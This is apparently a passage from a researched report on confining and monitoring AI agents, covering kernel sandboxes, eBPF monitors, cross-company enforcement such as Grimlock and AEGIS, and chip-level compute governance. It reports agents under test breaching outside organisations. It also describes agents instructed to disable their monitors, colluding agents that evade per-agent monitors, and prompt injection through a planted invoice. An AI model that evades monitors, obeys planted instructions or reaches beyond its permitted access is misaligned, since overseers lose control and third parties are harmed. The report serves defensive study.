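*Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?*, a page from NVIDIA, goes further and states that nobody can bypass these controls by escaping from the container. A container is a common form of sandbox that separates programs but lets them share the machine's kernel. Landlock's limits do stay with a process that breaks out of its container. But Landlock and seccomp are part of the shared kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can defeat them along with the container. For this reason, Lu and colleagues put a user-space kernel between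 the agent and the machine's kernel.

*NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) dates OpenShell version 0.1.0 to 28 September 2026 and reports that Cadence, Slack and Gecko Robotics are adopting it for particular uses. In October, NVIDIA (2026) published a standard design for running OpenShell across a company, and Microsoft and Red Hat provided templates for their own products. LeMagIT (2026) judged in *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* that the cost and the work of managing it still looked considerable.

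OpenShell can confine the purchasing agent to a folder of orders and a few servers. Within those limits, its kernel rules allow foolish orders as well as sensible ones.

### Whether the kernel is only a backstop

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect. Errico argues that kernel monitoring can't do this alone. The compliance company Vanta has since donated AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, where a working group is developing it further.

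The specification sorts actions into four kinds:

- Some are always forbidden, such as deleting a company's main database.
- Some are normally allowed but wrong in context, such as emailing an outsider straight after reading customer records.
- Some are normally refused but right in context, such as deleting records when the user has asked the agent to clear out test data.
- Some are too uncertain to decide, and the system should suspend them until it has more information.

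Errico rates the kernel as the hardest place to bypass and a good place to enforce absolute prohibitions. For the other three kinds, a system needs to know what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far, and system calls don't contain the user's request. AARM therefore bars vendors from claiming to meet the specification with kernel monitoring alone. It recommends the kernel as a backstop behind a check with more context, for example in a gateway or inside the agent's own software.

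ActPlane's results contradict Errico's claim that a kernel monitor can't detect, without help from the application, whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. ActPlane's and ContractWarden's labels both track that sequence inside the kernel. A kernel program can record earlier events and use them to block a later one.

The kernel can enforce a decision that depends on context, provided that something else supplies the context. ActPlane's kernel program applied the rules, but a language model had written them after reading the task or the project's files, which the kernel can't interpret. Among policies that involve several events, 95 percent needed this kind of context. Argus gets its context from the user's request. It uses eBPF to collect the text and interprets it outside the kernel.

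In ActPlane's coding test, checks on tool calls missed almost every violation hidden inside another file, so the kernel was the main defence against those violations. "Backstop" still seems too modest a word for that role, because it suggests a layer that catches the occasional failure of a better one. Tool-call checks have access to more information about an action's purpose, so a company that controls the laptop has good reason to use both.

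### The five tests on the employee's laptop

The employer owns the laptop, so it clearly has the authority to control the kernel. Someone still has to write the rules, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied whether people who must approve a list of files for every task would choose well or tire of it.

Kernel monitoring can also stop an action in time, if the employer chooses the right mechanism. Kernel hooks can refuse a file change or a connection before it happens, and Argus can hold one while it decides whether to allow it. ActPlane's stronger response is to kill the offending process, but it does this only after the operation. This can stop a long series of actions partway through, but it is too late if the first action did the damage.

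Kernel monitoring resists tampering well as long as the agent lacks administrator rights. In fifteen of Argus's attack scenarios, the agent was told to find the monitor and shut it down, and no attempt succeeded with any of the four models. But these research systems all assume that the kernel is sound. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance warns that eBPF is itself a privileged target for attackers, where tampering with memory can go unnoticed. Lu and colleagues assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism, so they also have to assume that their own has no exploitable flaws.

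Kernel monitoring's coverage is nearly complete in principle, but the tools cover less. Argus follows the processes that descend from one agent, so it can't connect the actions of two agents that run separately and pass work to each other. ContractWarden leaves out some channels that programs use to exchange data. All of these systems also depend on Linux. Kashyap and colleagues note that the Windows version of eBPF lacks features that Argus needs, so the employee's Windows laptop would have to rely on the sensors that security vendors sell.

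The kernel does worst on the test of sight, as the bearings order shows. The laptop opens one encrypted connection to the AI company and another to the employer's cloud tenant, as it does for every order. The supplier, quantity and price are inside the encrypted data. Probes like AgentSight's could recover that text on a suitable machine, but it would be a proper request for bearings. The supplier's agent later sends the orchestrator an invoice with the false account number, and that invoice never reaches the laptop.

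## Following an agent onto machines with other owners

The invoice reaches the orchestrator, which runs in the employer's cloud tenant. If the employer rents a whole virtual machine there, the employer's sensor can record the encrypted connection to the supplier, and probes like AgentSight's could copy the order and the invoice. But the supplier's agent read the planted instruction on a machine with a separate kernel, and the employer has no record of that step.

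Whoever owns that kernel doesn't have to install the employer's sensor, send the employer reports, or stop an agent because the employer objects. The supplier has a good reason to refuse, because a kernel sensor would let one customer watch the supplier's dealings with all the others.

The supplier's view is just as limited. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a supplier that receives a properly authenticated request from a customer's agent but can't tell what the employee originally asked for, what limits the customer set, or whether a planted instruction changed the task on the way. The customer can hand over its log, but in a dispute that log is only the customer's account.

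Li and Xia draw the boundary around whatever one authority can change without anyone else's approval. By that definition, the employer's laptop and cloud software are inside the same boundary, even though they run on separate kernels. The supplier's agent is outside it, even if it runs in the same data centre.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that logs, identity systems and monitoring all stop at this boundary unless somebody builds a way to join them. It adds that a company has to rely on cooperation, a contract's dispute procedure or the courts to reverse an action that another company has already accepted, and all of these are much slower than an agent.

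### What any monitor can enforce

More sensors would not entirely remove the difficulty. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by following a program's steps and halting it when the next step would break a policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system controls work this way.

Let σ be one run of a program, written as a sequence of steps, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the policy. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce the policy only if it meets three conditions:

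- P judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs the program might have made.
- A violation is permanent. If P fails for the steps τ taken so far, it also fails for τ followed by any continuation.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) fails, it already fails for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. They forbid some bad event that the monitor can detect from the steps up to that point.

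In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. ContractWarden and ClawLess apply much the same rule to agents.

A strict ban on leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose an agent orders 400 bearings if the company has signed a confidential contract, and 200 if it hasn't. Whether an order for 400 gives away the secret depends on what the agent would have ordered without the contract, which the record of a single run doesn't contain. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, which also blocks some harmless actions.

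Schneider also discussed purchases. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service. The monitor can't make the seller provide the service, because the seller can choose to do nothing.

The monitor must also be able to halt the program. Schneider pointed out that nobody can enforce a fixed limit on how long users wait, because a monitor can't stop time. Similarly, the employer could watch the supplier's agent but not halt it, even if the supplier sent a live copy of every event on its machine.

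### Two permitted steps that disclose customer data

Schneider showed that monitors working together enforce the combination of the policies that each enforces alone. He considered this an advantage, because a designer can split a complicated policy into parts and give each machine one part. The method works if everything that a part depends on happens on one machine, which is often not the case for agents that cross between companies.

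Suppose the manufacturer wants the bearings delivered straight to its customers. The customers have agreed to let it share their details with its suppliers but nobody else. The orchestrator reads the customer file and sends the supplier a list of delivery addresses. The manufacturer's rules allow this because the supplier is approved. The supplier's agent then posts the list on an online freight exchange to get quotes from carriers. The supplier's rules allow this because carriers need to know where to deliver. Together, the two steps disclose customer data to outsiders.

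On other days, the supplier delivers with its own lorries, or the list contains the manufacturer's own warehouses, which are not secret. That gives three possible runs:

| Run | Record of the employer's monitor | Record of the supplier's monitor | Customer data disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orchestrator reads customer file, sends list | Agent receives list, posts it on freight exchange | Yes |
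| B | Orchestrator reads customer file, sends list | Agent receives list, books the supplier's own lorry | No |
| C | Orchestrator reads warehouse file, sends list | Agent receives list, posts it on freight exchange | No |

The employer's monitor has the same record in runs A and B and must decide before the supplier's agent does anything, so it can't permit B without also permitting A. The supplier's monitor has the same record in A and C, because a list of addresses doesn't show whose they are, so it can't permit C without also permitting A. If the two monitors allow the harmless runs, B and C, they will therefore also allow the disclosure in A, however well each one works.

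Either company could prevent it with a stricter rule. The employer could refuse to send addresses to suppliers, or the supplier could stop using the freight exchange, but then legitimate deliveries would fail too. Neither company has enough information to enforce the right policy alone, but a single monitor that received both companies' events and could halt both agents could enforce it with a few more states than Schneider's example.

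### What would have to cross the boundary

To tell run A from run C, the supplier's monitor has to know where the addresses came from. The list could carry a label with that information, or both companies could write to a shared log that the monitor checks before the list goes any further.

*Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, uses labels that name everyone allowed to read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only readers named on both labels may read the result. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. Data may leave the system only if its label names every recipient. In the delivery example, the customer list would carry the label {manufacturer, supplier}, which doesn't include the freight exchange, so the supplier's monitor would block the posting. The warehouse list could be posted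 because its label would include the exchange.

The supplier's software would have to understand the manufacturer's labels, keep them attached to the data while its agent works, and act on them. The agent's language model makes this hard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output has to carry every restriction on anything in the input. If the input includes ten customers' orders, everyone outside the supplier might be barred from reading anything the agent writes.

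This build-up of restrictions is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of agents arranged in different ways in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Some features of the arrangement correlated strongly with how much usefulness the system lost, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of agents and how tools were divided among them also made a substantial difference. Sensible design can therefore limit label creep, but here the design would have to span two companies.

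Labels also need exceptions. The carrier that wins the job needs the delivery address, so someone has to authorise that release, which security researchers call declassification. The manufacturer would have to do this, because it made the promise to the customers. The supplier's agent would then have to wait mid-task for an answer from another company.

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler measure that doesn't need the supplier's help. The employer's agent works only with placeholders such as "customer 14", and separate software fills in the real details that each recipient is allowed to see. The manufacturer could order the bearings this way and give the addresses directly to a carrier it had chosen. This avoids the problem only where the supplier can do its job without the data.

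The shared log raises different problems. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) sets a demanding standard for disputes between organisations: the record should show who asked whom to do what, and a neutral party should be able to verify it without trusting either operator. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They acknowledge that a signature shows only that the company has committed itself to that account, not that the action took place. The company may also have left something out.

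A log can help prevent the disclosure only if the supplier's monitor checks it before the agent posts the list. Otherwise it is evidence for a later dispute. The log must also link the list posted on the freight exchange to the customer file it came from. Many logs store a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that readers can't see the contents. Identical files have the same hash, but if the supplier's agent reformats the list, the hash changes completely and can no longer be matched to the customer file.

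Companies would probably prefer to share much less than this. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) design a system in which organisations exchange only the public keys needed to check each other's certificates. Each organisation keeps its own rules and log, and checks outside requests when they arrive. The researchers tested ATI on simulated groups of university offices with five language models and 14 kinds of attack, and the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 percent.

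ATI worked best when the receiving organisation could recognise the problem from the request itself. It stopped every attack that used a stolen or expired certificate. Adding a rule that lets outsiders read but not change an organisation's records raised the share of unauthorised changes that were stopped from 16 to 71 percent. That rule would not work for the purchasing agent, which has to place an order in the supplier's system.

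In one attack, which resembled the delivery case, a single request gathered private data from two offices and combined it into a profile. ATI stopped 32 percent of these attempts, compared with 31 percent with no defence. A legitimate task involving two offices looks exactly the same, so Nguyen and Husain chose to have ATI flag such requests for review instead of blocking them. Their simulation had one monitor that received every call from every organisation, which real companies would lack. Even with this complete view, a monitor may still be unable to distinguish an attack from a legitimate task if the rules don't specify which purposes are legitimate.

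### Grimlock: a guard on both machines

In *Grimlock* (May 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the games company Roblox propose a way to extend kernel enforcement from one machine to another. Each agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. Each host also runs a guard program in a second confidential virtual machine, and the guard handles all the agent's network traffic.

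If the employer and the supplier both used Grimlock, the orchestrator's order would pass through these steps:

1. The orchestrator opens an ordinary network connection. eBPF programs at the edge of its virtual machine redirect the connection to the employer's guard, so the agent's code doesn't need to change and can't avoid the guard.
2. The guard notes which agent is calling, where the connection is going, what permission the agent wants and when the request expires.
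3. The employer's guard and the supplier's guard set up an encrypted channel with TLS 1.3, the standard protocol for secure web connections.
4. Before any of the order goes through, the guards derive a value from that channel's secrets. The calculation also includes a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the requested permission.
5. The supplier's side returns attestation evidence that contains a hash of this value.
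6. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a scope token, a short-lived permission that is valid only on this channel.
7. The supplier's guard checks the token's permission, recipient, expiry time and channel. If everything matches, it decrypts the order and passes it to the supplier's agent.

The value in step 4 ties the evidence to one channel. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine report from an approved machine and present it on behalf of another machine. Each channel produces a different value, so the verifier would detect a report from another channel. The scope token is also tied to the channel, so a thief can't use it on a different one.

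Grimlock does well on timing because the receiving agent gets nothing until the checks have passed. It also addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about relying on old checks, since permissions are short-lived and apply to a single channel. But Wu and colleagues' short paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much delay the guards add, how many connections they can handle, or whether the design withstands attacks.

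Both hosts would have to agree to run a good deal of common technology:

- processors that support confidential virtual machines, with a separate one for each agent;
- a guard in its own confidential virtual machine, with eBPF programs that send all the agent's traffic to it;
- a Linux kernel that can encrypt and decrypt TLS traffic itself;
- the Grimlock protocol, including a permanent control connection between the two hosts.

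The two owners would also need a verifier they both accept, and they would have to agree on what each permission allows. The paper refers to "operator policy" as if there were one operator. That fits a company like Roblox that runs its own agents in several clouds and can choose the software on both ends. A manufacturer and a supplier would first have to settle whose policy the verifier applies.

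Grimlock would help only partly with the delivery list. The supplier's guard also handles the connection to the freight exchange, so it is in the right place to refuse the posting. But scope tokens describe what one agent may ask of another and don't label the data. The paper doesn't explain how a restriction in the first token would carry over to the next connection, or how a guard should treat a freight exchange or a bank that has no guard of its own.

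Grimlock would not stop the false invoice either. The supplier's agent could be running the approved software when it reads the planted instruction. It would then send the wrong account number through a genuine channel with a valid token.

### AEGIS: one graph for a whole supercomputer

AEGIS gathers events from many machines in one place, as the delivery case seemed to require. Li, Niu and colleagues designed it in November 2026 for scientific agents on supercomputers (*Attestation is All You Need*). A supercomputer consists of many connected machines, called nodes, that usually share a file system. An agent there works with its user's full permissions, so an instruction planted in a shared data file can turn it against any project the user belongs to. The agent can then send out stolen data inside its normal encrypted messages to the model.

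Each agent starts with a signed profile that lists the files, servers and tools it may use and how much data it may send. The profile is tied to the agent's job number in Slurm, the program that assigns work to the nodes. A collector on each node uses eBPF to record six kinds of system call. Once a second, the collector signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the agent's behaviour with its profile.

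The verifier also adds the events to a graph that covers all the agents. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, the verifier raises an alert, because the two may be passing stolen data. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

The researchers tested four kinds of attack, and AEGIS detected each one in all three trials. In separate controlled tests with the comparison between agents switched off, AEGIS missed the attack in which two agents cooperated but still caught the other three. A monitor that analysed each agent on its own missed all four. These results support the argument from the delivery case, although the researchers built the attacks themselves and took their direct measurements on a single node.

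AEGIS can have this view because one organisation runs the supercomputer. That organisation starts every job, so no agent runs without a profile. It also installs the collectors, operates the verifier and can suspend any job through Slurm. Li, Niu and colleagues assume all of this, and recommend the design for sites that control how jobs start and can stop them.

Two companies would have to negotiate each of these. The manufacturer would want the supplier's file and network activity every second, including the supplier's work for the manufacturer's competitors. The supplier would have to let someone else suspend its agents. Connecting agents across companies would also be technically harder. AEGIS can connect two agents because both use the same file under the same name, but a list sent between companies arrives as a message, and the supplier's agent may save it under any name. The verifier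 would still need a label or some other way to recognise it.

Even with a single operator, AEGIS mostly detects violations after they have begun. Its collector records a system call and lets it proceed, whereas a kernel hook can refuse the call. The record reaches the verifier only when the next bundle arrives. Li, Niu and colleagues state that the system doesn't prevent the first step of an attack.

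In the tests, bundles went out every second and detection took about half a second, largely because the researchers started each attack midway between bundles. An attack that began just after a bundle went out would have gone undetected for nearly a second. Detection took 50 milliseconds with bundles every tenth of a second, and five seconds with bundles every ten seconds. These figures don't include the time it takes to suspend the job.

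Between 50 and 519 bytes of data typically left the system before AEGIS detected an attack, which is enough to hold a password or an access key. The amount was small partly because the researchers used small messages in their attacks. On a gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second.

Evidence sent at intervals is more useful against slow attacks, such as copying a large archive, because the operator can stop them partway through. The payment in the bearings order is a single message, which the bank would already have by the time the next bundle reached the verifier.

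### When the other owner has agreed to nothing

Grimlock and AEGIS both need the cooperation of whoever runs the receiving machine, but an agent can also reach machines whose owners haven't agreed to cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

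On 14 October, the European Commission announced formal requests for information to try to establish what happened. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the last replies arrived on 24 November, almost four months after the disclosures. The Commission has declined to publish the number of incidents. A regulator can demand records from both sides of a boundary, while neither side can demand them from the other, but it does so long after the event.

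As of 6 December 2026, the Commission says it is still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission hasn't found either company in breach of the EU's AI Act. If it did, it could fine that company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

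The Act may not apply to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption clearly covers them. According to 黃, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face's customers in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

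## Controls built into AI chips

Some researchers and lawmakers want to build controls into AI chips, so that the controls work wherever the chips go, without relying on other owners to cooperate. Companies that share no software may still run their models on the same make of chip, because very few firms can design and manufacture advanced AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once.

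Researchers call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means processing power. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that a large training run needs, exporters can refuse to sell the chips, and anyone with access can count arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act already relies on such counts. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and it gives the developer extra duties. But developers supply the figures, and the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check them.

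Compute governance and its tools therefore developed around the training of large models and the export of chips. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The rating "requires R&D" means an idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings below are Ansari's, except the one for location checks, which comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

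| Control | What it measures | Who uses the result | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | How long the chip takes to answer a distant server | Chip maker or export authority | Feasible soon, in software |
| Usage meter | Arithmetic operations performed | Regulator or treaty inspector | Requires R&D |
| Licence that expires | Operations used since the last licence | The chip, which stops without a new licence | Requires R&D |
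| Limit on linking chips | Data passing between chips | The chip, which caps the rate | Counters exist, but the cap requires R&D |
| Workload report | Power, network traffic, use of cores and memory | Cloud company, which could inform a regulator | Deployable in cooperative clouds |

### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks have the most political support because of smuggling. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 during 2024 and 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes through universities and through traders in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate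 scrutiny over AI and national security*).

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance is at most v × t / 2.

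If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip connected only by fibre is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Through air or space, a signal travels at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. The higher limit is safer because a smuggler might use a radio link for part of the route.

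If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that rules out mainland China, because even the southern tip of Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out China.

A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. IAPS therefore considers the method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that it would give a general, country-level location. He added that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has no idea which exported chips to investigate first.

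The location check assumes that the right chip signed the answer. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another computer reply from an approved country. Slow networks can also make a chip in an approved country look too far away, so a late answer is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed checks with the alternatives. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that a useful method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, chips sent in by mail, inventory software, GPS and estimates based on network connections fell short on security. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar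 as physical inspections in all of them.

Feldgoise argues that the method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible on a large scale. CSET's findings count against this, at least for occasional checks that only need to identify a country. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

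### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July the bill was set to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports.

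House and Senate leaders later agreed to put all three into the final defence package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 4 December, Congress had not released the text, so the Act is not yet law. It has a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

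The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that owners can move smuggled chips before an expected audit. She also finds the deadline too long, but Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allows about the same time to put even near-term methods in place.

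Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Under a separate rule, companies would have to report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted it. This is sensible, because a smuggler's easiest option is to disconnect the chip so that it never responds. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to the government at about $12 million through 2031.

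How much the Act achieves will depend on what Commerce accepts. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET judged that inventory tools are not secure enough. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Nvidia's chief executive says in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), that no company can stop smuggling alone.

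The chip industry's trade association called the bill's location-check requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

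The Act addresses chip diversion, so a chip in an approved data centre would comply with it regardless of what the chip was computing. Controlling agents would therefore require one of the other mechanisms.

### Meters, licences and limits on links

A usage meter would count a chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU already has counters for arithmetic, memory use and traffic to other chips, but engineers designed them for debugging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings.

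Ansari describes a sturdier design by the researcher James Petrie, which combines a meter with a licence. It scatters about 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. A block would work roughly as follows:

1. It generates a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
2. A licensing authority signs a licence for that number, granting a certain amount of computing.
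3. The block checks the signature with a key stored permanently in the chip.
4. It deducts each computation from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, it switches off circuits that the chip needs in order to work.

An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but each one is physically exposed, with no enclosure around it.

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. This design puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. It can count operations without counting any twice. The design is called flexible because the guarantee processor could enforce new rules after the chip has been sold. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system.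 Nobody has published measurements of how much this monitoring would slow the chip down.

A limit on linking chips is aimed more narrowly at large training runs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. If each chip could exchange data quickly with only a few others, a buyer could use them for small jobs but couldn't easily combine them to train a large model. Designers could start with the H100's traffic counters and add circuits to enforce a maximum traffic level set by a licence.

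This limit would do little to control agents, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A limit tight enough to stop such a model from running would also block much ordinary business use.

All these designs are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would not be widespread until some time between late 2031 and spring 2034.

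### Inferring a chip's workload

Cloud companies can already learn something about their customers' work without reading it, because they record power consumption, network traffic and how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used. Ansari reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several cloud companies. Power readings alone are less specific, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as an AI model.

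Monfared and colleagues look for signals that survive when neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy. Their method is to give the chip a fresh problem, check the answer and time it. They use four kinds of problem:

- **Search puzzles** require the chip to try many possible answers, which occupies its cores and memory.
- **Large matrix multiplications** use the specialised circuits that do most of the work in AI models.
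- **Chains of calculations**, each of which needs the previous result, show whether the chip worked without interruption, because extra processors can't speed them up.
- **Memory tests** make the chip process data that should be in its own memory, and take longer if the data is somewhere else.

The examiner repeats the problems and compares the average time with a limit. If the chip should complete two rounds per second, for example, the average must be at most half a second. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with other work or that somebody has passed the problem to another machine.

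Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators and don't claim to prove how anyone uses a chip. The search puzzles also consume considerable power and generate heat. For agents, the main limitation is that the method can suggest that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but not whether it is helping someone buy bearings or steal passwords.

### The arithmetic of an agent's run

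A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a particular token. A long agent run might involve a million tokens and a model with 100 billion active parameters:

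2 operations × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁶ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the H100's top speed for this kind of work, would need 200 seconds for the run. In practice it would take longer, and long texts add some operations that this estimate leaves out. Even so, the run is about one fifty-millionth of the EU's training threshold, so a meter set to flag the training of large models would not detect it.

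A more sensitive meter wouldn't help much. Suppose the orchestrator's model reads the false invoice and writes an order to pay €4,800 into the attacker's account. The chip would have performed the same matrix multiplications, on slightly different numbers, to write the genuine account number. If the false account number were three tokens longer, the chip would perform 6 × 10¹¹ extra operations, or three millionths of the run, but the account numbers of two honest suppliers could differ in length by just as much.

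AI companies usually process requests from many customers together on the same chips, so the reading would also mix the purchasing agent's operations with those of other customers.

FlexHEG could in principle do better, because its guarantee processor monitors the data as well as the amount of arithmetic, so it might recover the text of the payment order. But it would need some way to interpret that text, probably another language model, and it still couldn't determine which account belongs to the supplier. The kernel monitors on the laptop had the same problem, even though the employer owned them.

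### How chips fare on the five tests

Chip-level control is therefore weakest on sight, and its coverage is not much better. AI chips run the model, but the harness and its tools usually run on ordinary processors. In the bearings order, the shell on the laptop, the orchestrator's connection to the supplier and the bank's payment system could all work without a GPU. A control in the chip could stop the model from writing the next instruction, but it couldn't recall one that the harness had already received or stop a script that the agent had left running on another machine.

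Chips do better on tamper resistance, at least against the agent, because a planted instruction can't rewrite circuits. The chip's owner is a greater threat, since they physically possess the chip and have years to experiment on it. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the seals used in nuclear inspections, which don't have to be unbreakable if an inspector can tell that someone has broken them. This requires the owner to let inspectors in, so it won't work against smugglers.

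How quickly the authority can stop a chip depends on how often its licence needs renewing. A chip with a monthly allowance could complete thousands of agent runs after the authority decided to stop it. To prevent a single payment, its licence would have to be renewed every few minutes or seconds, and the authority would have to learn about the false invoice before the model finished writing the order. A short renewal period would also carry the same risk as a faulty CrowdStrike update. If the licensing service failed, chips around the world could stop within minutes, including those in hospitals and banks.

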